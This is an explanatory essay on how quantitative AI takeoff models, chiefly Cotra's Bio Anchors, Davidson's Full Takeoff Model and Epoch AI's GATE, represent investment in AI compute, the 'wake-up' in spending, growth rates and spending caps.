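# Investment dynamics and the spending wake-up in AI takeoff models

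## How does spending enter a model of AI takeoff?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it. Since about 2020, researchers have built quantitative models to estimate when this period will come and how long it will last. These models rely on the observation that developers have so far made AI more capable largely by using more computing power. Because computing power costs money, a modeler has to decide how much of the world's output goes into AI compute each year, and whether AI's growing usefulness changes that amount.

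AI spending was small relative to the world economy when this work began. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated that investment in AI software and hardware was in the tens of billions of dollars. That was less than a thousandth of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, which is roughly $100 trillion. Spending therefore had a lot of room to grow, and how fast it does so differs between models.

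Developers produce an AI model through a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit a very large body of data. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that the largest published run as of July 2022 took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

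Better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations. Modelers account for this with effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Davidson measures efficiency relative to 2020 algorithms, so if developers can train a system with half the operations it would have needed in 2020, each operation counts double.

Davidson, who did this work for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines takeoff length as the number of years between the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the point when it could readily automate all of them. The definition weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. Davidson concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but 5% might reflect a single success such as automated driving, and by 50% AI might already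 have transformed the economy. Other researchers define takeoff by economic growth. Paul Christiano, for instance, calls it slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Task automation is harder to measure than growth, but it can be translated more directly into compute, and therefore into spending.

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though Davidson finds anything from one to eight plausible. Takeoff length is roughly this gap divided by how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run.

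### The growth identity

Three quantities multiply together to give that effective compute:

effective compute in the largest run = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Better chips raise FLOP per dollar, and better training methods raise algorithmic efficiency. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the growth rates then add up as well:

g(effective compute) = g(dollars) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(algorithmic efficiency)

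Here g is an instantaneous growth rate, meaning that a quantity is multiplied by e to the power g in a year. A rate of 22% means growth of about 25% over the year. Unlike ordinary annual percentages, the instantaneous rates of factors that are multiplied together can be added. If three factors each rise by an ordinary 32% in a year, their product rises by about 130%, not 96%. Dividing g by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, converts it to orders of magnitude per year.

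The identity is true by definition, so it doesn't explain why any of its terms would grow. The terms also aren't independent, since money spent on chip research eventually raises FLOP per dollar. "Dollars" can mean the price of the computation that a run uses, in which case a longer run costs more. It can also mean the price of the chips, in which case a developer can get more FLOP from the same dollars by running them for longer, and the identity needs a separate term for run length. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the second meaning and lists run length separately.

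### The Bio Anchors spending path

The best-known early spending forecast is in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors. "TAI" is transformative AI, which Cotra defined in an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computation that a human brain performs, to estimate how much compute it would take to train TAI. Cotra then forecast when a developer could afford that much.

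Cotra expected spending on the most expensive training run to double about every six months until it reached $1 billion in 2025. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out Cotra's reasoning for the years after that. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash, and their market values were around ten times as large. Cotra thought a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project as lucrative as transformative AI, which would raise another $100 billion to $500 billion. So by 2040 a company could put hundreds of billions of dollars into one project. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would take part of the money, and Cotra guessed that the whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the final training run, which left about $100 billion for the run. Growth from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in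 2040 implies a doubling roughly every two years.

Spending can't keep growing at that pace, so Cotra set a cap based on earlier megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's US GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo program about 3.6% over its four peak years. Cotra assumed that no one would spend more than 1% of the largest country's GDP on a single training run. Once spending reached that cap, it could grow only as fast as that country's economy, at about 3% a year.

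Davidson's restatement of the path uses a slightly longer doubling time of 2.5 years, taken from Cotra's best-guess spreadsheet, which is an instantaneous growth rate of 28% a year. Cotra forecasts that FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency will each also grow at about 28% a year until they near their maximums.

| | Before the run costs 1% of US GDP | After |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of dollars spent on the run | 28% | 3% |
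| Growth of FLOP per dollar | 28% | 28% |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 28% | 28% |
| Growth of effective compute | 84% | 59% |
| Orders of magnitude per year | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Years to cross four orders of magnitude | 11 | 15 |

The two columns are limiting cases, because an actual crossing could begin before the cap and end after it. Suppose spending on the run reaches the cap of 1% of GDP after five years. Effective compute has by then grown by 1.8 orders of magnitude. The remaining 2.2 take another eight and a half years, so the whole crossing takes between thirteen and fourteen years. Spending growth adds little after the cap binds. If spending stopped growing altogether at that point, the crossing would take about sixteen years.

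If a training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and the cost doubles every 2.5 years, it will take about nineteen years to reach Davidson's cap of around $200 billion. The cap also depends on which economy companies can draw on. Davidson converts 1% of US GDP to 0.25% of GWP. A modeler who assumed that companies could draw on the whole world's economy, and set the cap at 1% of GWP, would allow two more doublings, or five more years of fast growth.

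Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, expected spending to grow much more slowly than Cotra did. Hadshar compares her path with their forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Their median forecast was that the most expensive experiment would cost $35 million in 2024, and that this figure would then double every 8.4 years until 2050, or grow by about 8% a year. Many of them had started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra estimated what a company could afford and worked backwards. By 2023 the largest run had already cost more than they expected for 2024.

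Cotra's path has done better. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which uses data from the research group Epoch AI, puts spending growth at about 2.5-fold a year, an instantaneous rate of 92%. This is slower than the fourfold annual growth Cotra expected up to 2025 but far faster than the 28% expected afterward. The 2026 retrospective judges the spending forecast pretty close. The large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% Cotra expected. But the data used to judge the spending forecast come mostly from the steep early part of the path, so they are weak evidence about the slower growth after 2025, which is the part the 84% describes.

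### One run, all AI compute, and running the models

The dollars in the growth identity are those spent on a single training run. The world's spending on AI compute is a larger quantity, and Davidson links the two with a further product:

dollars spent on the largest run = dollars spent on compute globally × fraction of global compute in the largest run

The largest training run can use a tiny fraction of the world's compute. Davidson cites an estimate that the world's stock of stand-alone graphics processors, the type of chip that developers use most for AI, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year of non-stop use. The largest run of mid-2022 used about one ten-thousandth of that. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even then a developer could have made the largest run many times larger by using a bigger share of the existing chips. The fraction can't rise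 forever, and once it stops rising, spending on the largest run can grow only as fast as total spending on compute.

A similar gap exists inside companies. In a comment under the *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024. The training run was about 6% of that total, and the rest went to other uses of compute, such as experiments, smaller models and serving customers. Crox concludes that the price of a training run is a poor guide to whether a company can afford it, because the company's total compute costs will be much higher.

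A limit on spending for one run can differ from a limit on total AI spending by a factor of ten or more, even when the two are worded similarly. If the largest run takes a tenth of all AI compute, a run that costs 1% of US GDP implies total spending of 10% of US GDP.

A third figure is capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centers and power equipment. Companies report it, so it is the easiest of the three to observe, but a data center bought this year will serve many runs and many customers over its life. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. This is only loosely comparable to the $200 billion cap that Cotra's model reaches more than a decade later, because investment buys equipment that outlasts the run, while Cotra priced only the computation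 the run uses.

Developers also need compute to run trained models, since every copy that does work needs chips. Davidson's definition of takeoff depends on both training and running models. AI could fully automate a task only if it is able to do the task and there is enough compute to replace everyone who does it now. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, a model that writes excellent emails has not automated the work until there is enough compute for its copies to write more than a billion a day.

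The difficulty of training the AI determines whether the bottleneck is spending on the largest training run or total spending. Davidson's median guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and that one copy would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run. Chips that can complete such a training run in a year could afterwards run about three trillion copies. In that case there is more than enough compute to run the AI, so spending on the largest training run determines when it arrives. If training took less than 10²⁸ FLOP, Davidson thinks there might be too few chips to run enough copies to speed up even AI research very much, and total spending would matter more.

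Developers can also trade training compute against runtime compute. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a math problem and picking the best improved performance as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. A smaller training run may therefore be enough if developers have plenty of money to run the finished model for longer.

### Three ways to model spending

In Bio Anchors, spending follows a fixed path set by the year and the cap, so the forecast for 2035 is the same whether AI earns nothing or trillions of dollars in 2034. This makes the arithmetic simple, but it is hard to believe that investors would ignore AI's earnings.

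In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, spending starts to grow faster once AI can automate a set share of tasks. Davidson acknowledges that the model leaves out investors' incentives, and calls its treatment of investment "hacky."

In Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model, a forward-looking planner chooses each year's investment to maximize the value of future consumption, so spending can rise long before AI has earned the money back.

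## What is the wake-up in the Full Takeoff Model, and how does it work?

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (FTM), wake-up is the point at which investors and governments grasp how much AI could earn and start increasing their spending on it faster. Davidson expects a wake-up because spending on AI was small compared with its potential value. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he argues that AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, and probably hundreds. When he wrote, AI chips brought in perhaps $20 billion a year, and the whole chip industry about $550 billion. Governments and chipmakers already saw AI as strategically important, but Davidson thought their actions implied that they greatly underestimated it.

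He expects powerful governments, militaries and the leaders of large technology companies to change their minds before AI can do all cognitive work. This would happen at the latest once AI was producing tens of trillions of dollars a year, but impressive demonstrations would more likely persuade them much earlier.

### The trigger

In Davidson's best-guess settings, wake-up happens when AI automates 6% of cognitive tasks. He estimates that the AI of the early 2020s could automate less than 1%. About half of the world's $100 trillion output goes to workers, so 6% of that work is worth roughly $3 trillion a year. By the same rough method, Davidson values 20% of tasks at $10 trillion a year.

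The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies the online version of the model, describes a simulation built on three production functions, which are formulas that calculate output from inputs. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes in capital, labor and effective compute, and the results determine how much capital, compute and automation there is in the next time step. As the largest training run grows, AI can do more tasks. Once 6% of tasks are automated, the model switches to faster growth rates for investment.

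In the FTM, AI automates a task as soon as it can, provided there is enough compute to run it. In the real world the delay could last years, so applying the 6% threshold to the tasks AI can automate would give an earlier wake-up date than applying it to the tasks AI is actually automating.

The trigger can also be expressed in compute. Davidson puts full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP and 20% automation four orders of magnitude lower, at 10³² FLOP. To place the other percentages, the model's code divides this gap into seven equal steps. Automation of 20% of tasks is seven steps below full automation, 10% is eight and a half, 5% is nine and a half, and the first tasks are ten and a half. Interpolating between 5% and 10% puts wake-up at about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is a twentieth of the compute for 20% automation, but more than two million times that of the largest published run of mid-2022.

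Under this method, assuming that full automation is harder can make wake-up come earlier. Suppose a user of the model decides that full automation needs a thousand times more compute than Davidson thinks, but still expects 20% automation at 10³² FLOP. The seven steps must then cover seven orders of magnitude instead of four, so each step is longer, and the requirements for 5% and 10% automation fall. Wake-up then needs only about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP and comes about 2.4 years earlier, although the user has learned nothing new about the easy tasks that trigger it. The wake-up date shouldn't be treated as more reliable than the formula, which Davidson chose partly for convenience.

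### Growth before wake-up

Spending already grows before wake-up. Davidson expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $4 billion, 400 times the estimated $10 million cost of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. He guessed that spending on the relevant chips would grow about fivefold over the same period. The largest run would therefore use a share of the world's compute about 80 times as large as PaLM's. After 2030 the model holds this share constant until wake-up, so spending on the largest run grows only as fast as spending on compute in general.

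Davidson thinks the largest run could realistically use at most about 10% of a year's worth of the world's compute, which a developer could reach by using 30% of all chips for four months. In 2022 the largest run was three to four orders of magnitude below this maximum. He projects that the gap will shrink to one to two orders of magnitude by 2030, so an early wake-up leaves more room than a late one for a sudden increase in the size of the largest run.

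Davidson assumes that spending on software research grows 20% a year before wake-up. For hardware research, he gives growth rates of 4%, 5% and 7% in different parts of the report. The 7% is growth in the number of hardware researchers in the FTM, while the lower figures are recent growth in real spending.

### Growth after wake-up

The table compares Davidson's central estimates, all as instantaneous rates. In the first three rows, the rates up to 2030 follow from his projections for 2030.

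| | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on compute, counted in chips | about 20% up to 2030 | 22% |
| Share of world compute in the largest run | about 55% up to 2030, then constant | 75% until it reaches its maximum |
| Spending on the largest run | about 75% up to 2030, then as fast as world spending | 97%, later 22% |
| Spending on hardware research | 4% to 7% | 17% |
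| Spending on software research | 20% | 25% |

The 97% is the sum of 75% growth from giving the largest run a larger share of the world's chips and 22% growth from making more chips. At this rate, spending on the largest run multiplies by about 2.6 each year and would grow about 20-fold in three years. A factor of ten would come from the larger share and only a factor of two from making more chips. Once the share reaches its maximum, only the 22% growth remains. World spending on compute is capped separately, at a percentage of gross world product.

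Wake-up's largest effect on training is therefore to concentrate compute that would have existed anyway. Global chip output grows hardly any faster than Davidson already expected for the 2020s.

Davidson gives two growth rates for the share. The summary of his chapter on investment and its closing calculation use 75%, but the discussion in between arrives at 110%. His arithmetic treats both as instantaneous rates, with 75% giving an order of magnitude every three years and 110% giving one every two. The gap therefore can't be explained by converting an instantaneous 75% to an ordinary annual growth rate, which would be 112%. With 110%, spending on the largest run would at first grow at 132% rather than 97%. The lower figure fits his published results better. Davidson reports that rising investment alone would at first increase effective compute in the largest run by about 0.7 orders of magnitude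 a year, and later by 0.4. Adding 97% for spending, 31% for algorithms and roughly 25% for chips gives 0.67 orders of magnitude a year, while using 132% for spending would give 0.82.

Little evidence supports either figure. From 2012 to 2018, the compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold, a rate of 210%. Davidson subtracts 30% for better chips and 30% for growth in the total amount spent on them, which leaves 150% for growth in the share, or an order of magnitude every 18 months. He expects slower growth after wake-up because developers would have to make a single computation run efficiently across far more chips, and because factories that make other kinds of chips would have to switch to AI chips. But he can imagine anything from an order of magnitude every four years (55%) to two in one year (450%).

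At the fast end of that range, one buyer would make a deal with Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, for most of a year's output, and use the chips to train a model with 100 times as much compute as any before. If AI that can do all cognitive tasks needed only 100 times as much compute as AI that can do 20% of them, this one purchase could take AI through the whole of takeoff. Davidson points out that developers could prevent this by scaling up early, while AI is still weak, which would leave no room for such a jump later. But scaling up early might itself cause wake-up and bring advanced AI forward by many years.

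### Where the 22% comes from

Davidson assumes that after wake-up the world will want more AI chips than it can make. The growth of compute then depends on how quickly manufacturers can expand, and buyers' willingness to pay no longer matters much. No one has seen the chip industry expand under that much demand, so Davidson looks for comparable cases.

| Evidence | Growth rate | What Davidson takes from it |
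|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the chip industry | 6% (2012–2020), 18% (2018–2020) | 5–20% |
| Revenue of TSMC | 14% (2011–2021), 29% (2019–2021) | 15–30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time needed to build a chip factory | 14–35% | 10–25% |

The revenue of the whole chip industry is the least informative of these, because ordinary demand limited it. Demand limited TSMC less, because the Taiwanese company, which manufactures chips designed by others, can take customers from its rivals. Its capital expenditure was growing at 35%, which suggests that the recent jump in revenue came mainly from real expansion rather than higher prices. But its workforce grew at only 8%, and Davidson doubts that output could grow at 30% for long without faster hiring. TSMC could also recruit experts from its competitors, which the industry as a whole can't do.

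Munitions are an example of an industry whose customers suddenly wanted as much as it could make. Munitions output mostly grew at 20% to 45% a year in the countries Davidson looked at, and at up to 80% in the United States, although American production started from a much lower share of the economy. Davidson uses only the lower part of this range, because wartime governments got much of their growth by converting existing factories, and no one can convert a car plant to make advanced chips.

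The factory estimate is calculated from the time it takes to build a chip factory, which is two to five years. If the staff of every existing factory could help build another in that time while training people to run it, the number of factories would double every two to five years, a continuous growth rate of 14% to 35% a year. Davidson considers this assumption aggressive.

He then averages the midpoints of the last three ranges: (22.5% + 25% + 17.5%) / 3 ≈ 22%. Including the chip industry's revenue would have lowered the result to 19%. He leaves out the market for AI chips, which was growing at about 30%, because AI chips were probably displacing other chips on existing production lines, and that can't continue once they make up most of the output. He would be surprised if the true figure were below 10% or above 40%, since 40% would mean doubling production in less than 21 months.

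Davidson calls his investment figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data." The 22% calls for caution partly because the high figures for the chip industry and TSMC each cover only two years, while longer periods give 6% and 14%. The FTM needs a rate that manufacturers can sustain, and ten years of growth at 22% would multiply the world's chip output by nine.

Davidson labels the 22% as growth in spending, but he counts chips and treats "FLOP per dollar" as FLOP per chip. The figure therefore leaves out the price increases that a rush of buyers would cause. Suppose buyers double their spending in a year, but factories can supply only 25% more chips. The price per chip rises by 60%, and chipmakers' revenue doubles. The FTM counts this as growth of 22%, because only the extra chips add compute. Anyone who compares the model with companies' reported spending has to remove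 price increases from the reported figures first.

New chips also add to a stock of older ones, so if annual production starts to grow faster, growth in the total stock takes a while to catch up. The FTM tracks production and stock separately, which makes takeoff slightly slower than the simple rates imply.

### Research spending and the ten-year lag

Investors who have woken up would also pay for research into better chips. To estimate how fast this spending could grow, Davidson looks at earlier efforts to expand research quickly, many of them American programs of the early Cold War. US defense research grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and civilian research at 17% from 1950 to 1966. Space research grew at 36% from 1954 to 1966, but it started from almost nothing. All federal research grew at 11% from 1937 to 1953, a period that includes World War II, but Davidson doesn't trust this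 figure much. Among chip companies with fast-growing sales, Nvidia increased its research spending at 19% a year from 2016 to 2021, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, at 17%. TSMC increased its spending at only 4% to 5%.

Davidson settles on spending growth of 17% a year, which doubles spending about every four years. He would be surprised by a rate below 8% or above 35%. He thinks enough skilled people could move over from physics, finance and materials science to make 17% possible.

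The benefits arrive slowly because progress in Davidson's model depends on all research to date, not just this year's. Each time cumulative research doubles, FLOP per dollar doubles a fixed number of times, r. From 2006 to 2022, cumulative spending on chip research grew about 5.4% a year and the FLOP per dollar of graphics processors grew 28% a year, so r is 28 / 5.4, or about 5.2. Other periods give values from 4.3 to 7.1. If cumulative research grew at 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would grow at 5.2 × 17% = 88% a year, doubling roughly every nine months.

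But cumulative research doesn't start growing at 17% just because annual research does. Suppose annual spending has always grown at 5% and stands at R when wake-up comes. The total so far is then R / 0.05, or 20 times the current year's spending. After t years of growth at 17%, the total is

20R + R × (e^(0.17t) − 1) / 0.17

The growth rate of the total is annual spending, R × e^(0.17t), divided by this sum.

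| Years after wake-up | Growth of annual research | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 5% | 26% |
| 5 | 17% | 8% | 44% |
| 10 | 17% | 12% | 61% |
| 20 | 17% | 16% | 82% |

After ten years, chips are still improving at a rate well below the eventual 88%. Davidson likewise puts the lag at more than ten years. If takeoff lasts only a few years, most of the extra hardware research improves chips too late to affect it. The FTM also lowers r as chips approach physical limits, so actual growth would stay below the figures in the last column.

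Davidson worries that this makes the model too conservative. In the FTM, wake-up makes annual research spending grow faster but doesn't immediately raise its level. Investors who suddenly understood what AI was worth might raise spending at once. If annual research tripled overnight in the example above, cumulative research would immediately grow at 15% instead of 5%, and most of the lag would disappear.

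Davidson's argument for higher research spending supports a jump rather than gradual growth. If FLOP per dollar doubled, someone about to spend $1 trillion on compute for a training run could get the same compute for $500 billion, so the research behind that doubling would be worth up to $500 billion to them. The chip industry was spending about $70 billion a year on research. At 17% growth, that would take almost twelve years to reach $500 billion, and it's hard to see why investors would wait that long. The constraint would be the supply of researchers. Davidson notes that the number of papers on Covid-19 grew almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020, which shows how quickly scientists can change fields, but he doubts that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as established experts. Research is also hard to parallelize, so tripling the money would less than triple the progress.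 A jump in spending would therefore shorten the lag, but probably less than proportionally.

How much the lag matters also depends on what counts as hardware research. Davidson uses the research budget of the whole chip industry. Research on AI chips alone cost perhaps a few billion dollars a year, and was probably growing faster from its smaller base. He thinks this narrower category matters more in the short run, but that progress over longer periods depends on broader fields such as materials science. The FTM may therefore underestimate hardware progress in the first years after wake-up and overestimate it later.

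Wake-up changes software research much less. Davidson raises its growth from 20% to 25%, and would be surprised by growth below 15% or above 40%. The 20% estimate is based on the number of people publishing computer vision papers, adjusted for salaries. The same method gives 36% for language processing and 42% for research on graphs, which Davidson considers too high to be typical. He assumes that each doubling of cumulative software research doubles algorithmic efficiency 1.25 times, so 25% growth in research gives 31% growth in efficiency.

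All of these rates describe investment by people. As AI automates more of the research, its own contribution grows as well. In a simplified version of the FTM, if AI does a fraction f of the tasks in software research, then

research input = (human workers)^(1−f) × (AI compute)^f

AI's contribution to research growth is then f, the share of tasks AI does, times the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI's contribution reaches 25% when it does a quarter of the tasks, which matches the growth of human investment after wake-up. The two also match at about a quarter of tasks for hardware research, and at about 45% for chip production. Tasks that AI can't yet do would be a bottleneck and push these figures somewhat higher. So human investment after wake-up is the main driver of growth in AI research only early on, while AI's share of tasks rises from 6%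 to somewhere above 25%.

### Is a single switch realistic?

Davidson argues that wake-up should happen before AI can automate 20% of tasks. If people moved to the remaining 80%, each of those tasks would have a quarter more workers, and world output would rise by about 25%, or roughly $20 trillion a year. It is hard to imagine investors overlooking this. But this is only a reason to set the trigger below 20%, and choosing 6% rather than 3% or 12% is a judgment.

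In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects to treating the wake-up as a single moment. He regards this as a simplification made for convenience, and thinks the real wake-up is gradual, had already begun, and would intensify. He also thinks the model's date of around 2034 is far too late.

Davidson's figures partly support the idea of a gradual wake-up. Even before the trigger, he expects spending on the largest run to grow at about 75% a year until 2030, compared with 97% after the trigger. Investors who increase their spending 400-fold in eight years have already largely woken up. The trigger makes a much greater difference if it comes after 2030, when spending on the largest run grows only as fast as compute in general. The sharp break in the model therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the largest run's share of compute stops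 rising in 2030.

A reviewer answering Davidson's questions in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* makes a more general criticism, warning that the form of the model's equations could be completely wrong. The reviewer compares the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750, and suggests starting the model in 2012 to check how well it predicts the following ten years. This would be a useful test of the growth rates before wake-up, but it would reveal little about the rates afterward, because AI came nowhere near automating 6% of tasks in those years.

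Critics have also questioned how much progress the new money would buy. A boom attracts investors who know little about the technology and makes it harder for them to tell real experts from people who have recently started calling themselves experts. Competing companies and countries may also pay for the same research several times over. The usual answer is that secrecy, duplication and ill-informed investors are common in other industries too, so the historical data behind the model already reflect them. That is a fair answer for ordinary levels of hype, but excitement about AI shortly before full automation could exceed anything in those data, and more of the money might then be wasted than the FTM assumes.

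### Investors who do not weigh profits

The most serious gap in the FTM's treatment of investment is that it leaves out any comparison of costs with returns. A company that could automate 6% of the world's cognitive work would consider what customers would pay, what competitors would charge, and whether another training run would earn back its cost. In the FTM, spending grows at rates Davidson set, regardless of these factors.

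In reply to a reader who asked about profit incentives, Davidson conceded that AI companies might struggle to capture the value they create. They might then be unable to raise money for training runs much above, say, $5 billion, even after many investors and governments had woken up, which would slow takeoff. He projected that the largest run would already cost about $4 billion in 2030, so in this scenario wake-up would barely increase the size of training runs.

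AI developers may keep little of the benefit from automating a service, because automation expands the supply and lowers the price. In Davidson's example, if AI made a hundred times as much therapy available, the therapy industry would not become a hundred times as valuable. His equations for world output allow for this, but his equations for investment don't, so developers in the model increase their spending at the same rate however little of the benefit they keep.

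The error could also go the other way. Investors who expect large profits from full automation have a reason to spend heavily long before AI automates 6% of tasks, but the FTM cannot represent this spending. In his reply, Davidson said that Epoch AI was working on a model in which investment depends on future profits, and *GATE* (2025) is a model of this kind. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review based on about three hours with the GATE paper, Greenblatt considers GATE better than earlier models, including Davidson's, at representing how revenue from AI pays for more chip factories.

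## What limits how much the world can spend on AI compute?

If spending on AI compute grew at 22% a year indefinitely, it would eventually exceed gross world product (GWP), so a takeoff model needs something to slow that growth. In the FTM, spending grows at a set rate until it hits a hard cap, set as a fixed share of GWP, and after that it can grow only as fast as GWP. GATE has no such cap, but compute gets more expensive the faster the world tries to build it.

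### Caps in the Full Takeoff Model

The FTM caps world spending on compute at 10% of GWP, or roughly $10 trillion a year when Davidson wrote. The *Takeoff speeds report* derives this cap by comparing chips with workers. Wages are about 60% of output, and once AI plays the role that human brains play now, people might spend a similar share on renting chips to run it. Davidson lowers the figure to 10% because running AI has other costs besides chips, and because AI's work may cost less than human work does today. If cognitive work became abundant, scarce physical inputs would limit production, and more of the income could go to their owners. He doesn't estimate the size of either effect, so 5% or 20% would be about as easy to defend.

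Davidson also mentions a cap of 30%. He asks "Why 30%?" immediately after giving the figure of 10%, and a later footnote relies on 30%. These passages look like remnants of an earlier draft. The default is 10%, since he gives it as the model's current assumption and his explanation ends at that figure.

*GATE* puts the world's gross savings at around 27% of GWP. Spending 10% of GWP on compute would use more than a third of those savings. Spending 30% would exceed them, so people would have to consume less to pay for the chips.

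Another weakness of the comparison with wages is that it concerns the rent users pay on all chips in use, whereas the cap applies to what buyers spend in a year. While the stock of chips is growing quickly, buyers can spend more on new chips than the existing ones earn. AI that earned 10% of GWP could therefore attract more than 10% of GWP in investment for a time.

A separate cap limits the largest training run to about 10% of the world's compute. Together, the two caps allow a single run to cost up to about 1% of GWP, four times the limit in Bio Anchors. Davidson thinks this is reasonable because AI would by then be generating tens of trillions of dollars a year.

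Hardware research has its own cap of 3% of GWP, or about $2.5 trillion a year. This is more than the world spends on all research, which Davidson puts at about $2 trillion. To derive the cap, he assumes the chip industry's revenue is six times its research budget, although his figures of $550 billion for revenue and $70 billion for research give a ratio of nearly eight. If revenue grew to $30 trillion, a ratio of six would imply $5 trillion for research. He halves this because it is so far above current research spending.

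The $30 trillion comes from the old 30% cap. With compute spending capped at $10 trillion, the same ratio gives $1.7 trillion, or about 2% of GWP. The discrepancy hardly affects the model's results, because research spending that grows at 17% a year takes about twenty years to reach either figure.

The cap on compute rarely matters either. Davidson notes that in the FTM, AI can usually do all cognitive tasks before spending reaches 10% of GWP. In most runs of the model, the 22% growth rate limits spending instead.

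### How much room is left

The spending boom has used up much of the room below the cap. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and are likely to spend about twice as much in 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Some of that spending is unrelated to AI, but other companies and countries are also spending on AI. If we assume a round starting point of 0.8% of GWP, AI spending can grow by a factor of 12.5 before it reaches 10%.

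The time this takes is the natural logarithm of 12.5, which is 2.53, divided by the instantaneous growth rate. The table holds world output fixed.

| Growth rate of spending | Years from 0.8% to 10% of GWP | Years from 0.8% to 30% of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (the FTM after wake-up) | 11.5 | 16.5 |
| 47% (60% more each year) | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| 69% (doubling each year) | 3.6 | 5.2 |

At the FTM's growth rate, spending would probably reach the cap too late for the cap to affect a takeoff that began soon. If spending kept doubling every year, it would reach the cap around the end of the decade.

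If output grows, spending takes longer to reach the cap, since 10% of a larger economy is more money. With output growing at 3% a year, it takes 13.3 years instead of 11.5. Davidson expects AI that can do all cognitive work to make the world economy grow by at least 30% a year. Compute spending that grew at 22% would then fall as a share of output and might never reach the cap.

A factor of 12.5 is only 1.1 orders of magnitude, out of the four that Davidson expects takeoff to require. When Davidson wrote, sales of AI chips were about 0.02% of GWP, which left room for 2.7 orders of magnitude. The comparison is rough, because capital expenditure also pays for buildings and power equipment. Even if the world now spent its entire output on compute, spending would rise by only 2.1 orders of magnitude. The rest of the four would have to come from better chips, better algorithms, or giving the largest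 run a bigger share of the world's compute.

Higher prices would further limit how much compute could grow. If compute became 2.5 times as expensive, a 12.5-fold rise in spending would buy only five times as much. Because the FTM leaves out price increases, its cap effectively limits the number of chips.

### Rising costs in GATE

In GATE, consumption and investment together can't exceed world output, but the planner can devote any share of output to compute. Adjustment costs, the extra cost per unit of expanding a stock quickly, give the planner a reason to go slower. For ordinary physical capital, such as buildings and machines, the cost per unit relative to its base price is

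1 + aI / (2K)

Here I is the new capital added per year, K is the existing stock, and a is a time constant with a default of one year. If the world adds as much capital in a year as it already has (I = K), the average cost per unit is 1.5 times the base price, and the last unit costs twice the base price.

Adjustment costs are mild for the economy as a whole. GATE starts with about $450 trillion of physical capital and $105 trillion of yearly output. If everyone stopped consuming and put all output into new capital, the average unit would cost only about 11% more than the base price. The world would run out of output to invest long before adjustment costs became severe.

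The rule for compute is steeper. If x is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the average cost per unit relative to the base price is

[(1 + ax)^χ − 1] / (χax)

The exponent χ determines how sharply costs rise. With χ = 2, the formula reduces to 1 + ax/2, the rule for physical capital. The defaults for compute are a = 2 years and χ = 4, so doubling the stock in a year costs (3⁴ − 1) / 8 = 10 times the base price per unit.

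| Added in a year, as a share of the stock | Physical capital, average unit | Compute, average unit | Compute, last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 1.15 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 10 | 27 |

In GATE, the planner keeps adding compute until the last unit costs as much as it is worth. It expands the stock by half in a year if that unit is worth eight times the base price, and doubles it if the unit is worth 27 times. In the FTM, chip production grows at 22% after wake-up however valuable AI is. GATE seems more realistic, because manufacturers do respond to higher prices. But its default costs rise so steeply that even an enormous increase in AI's value makes compute grow only moderately faster.

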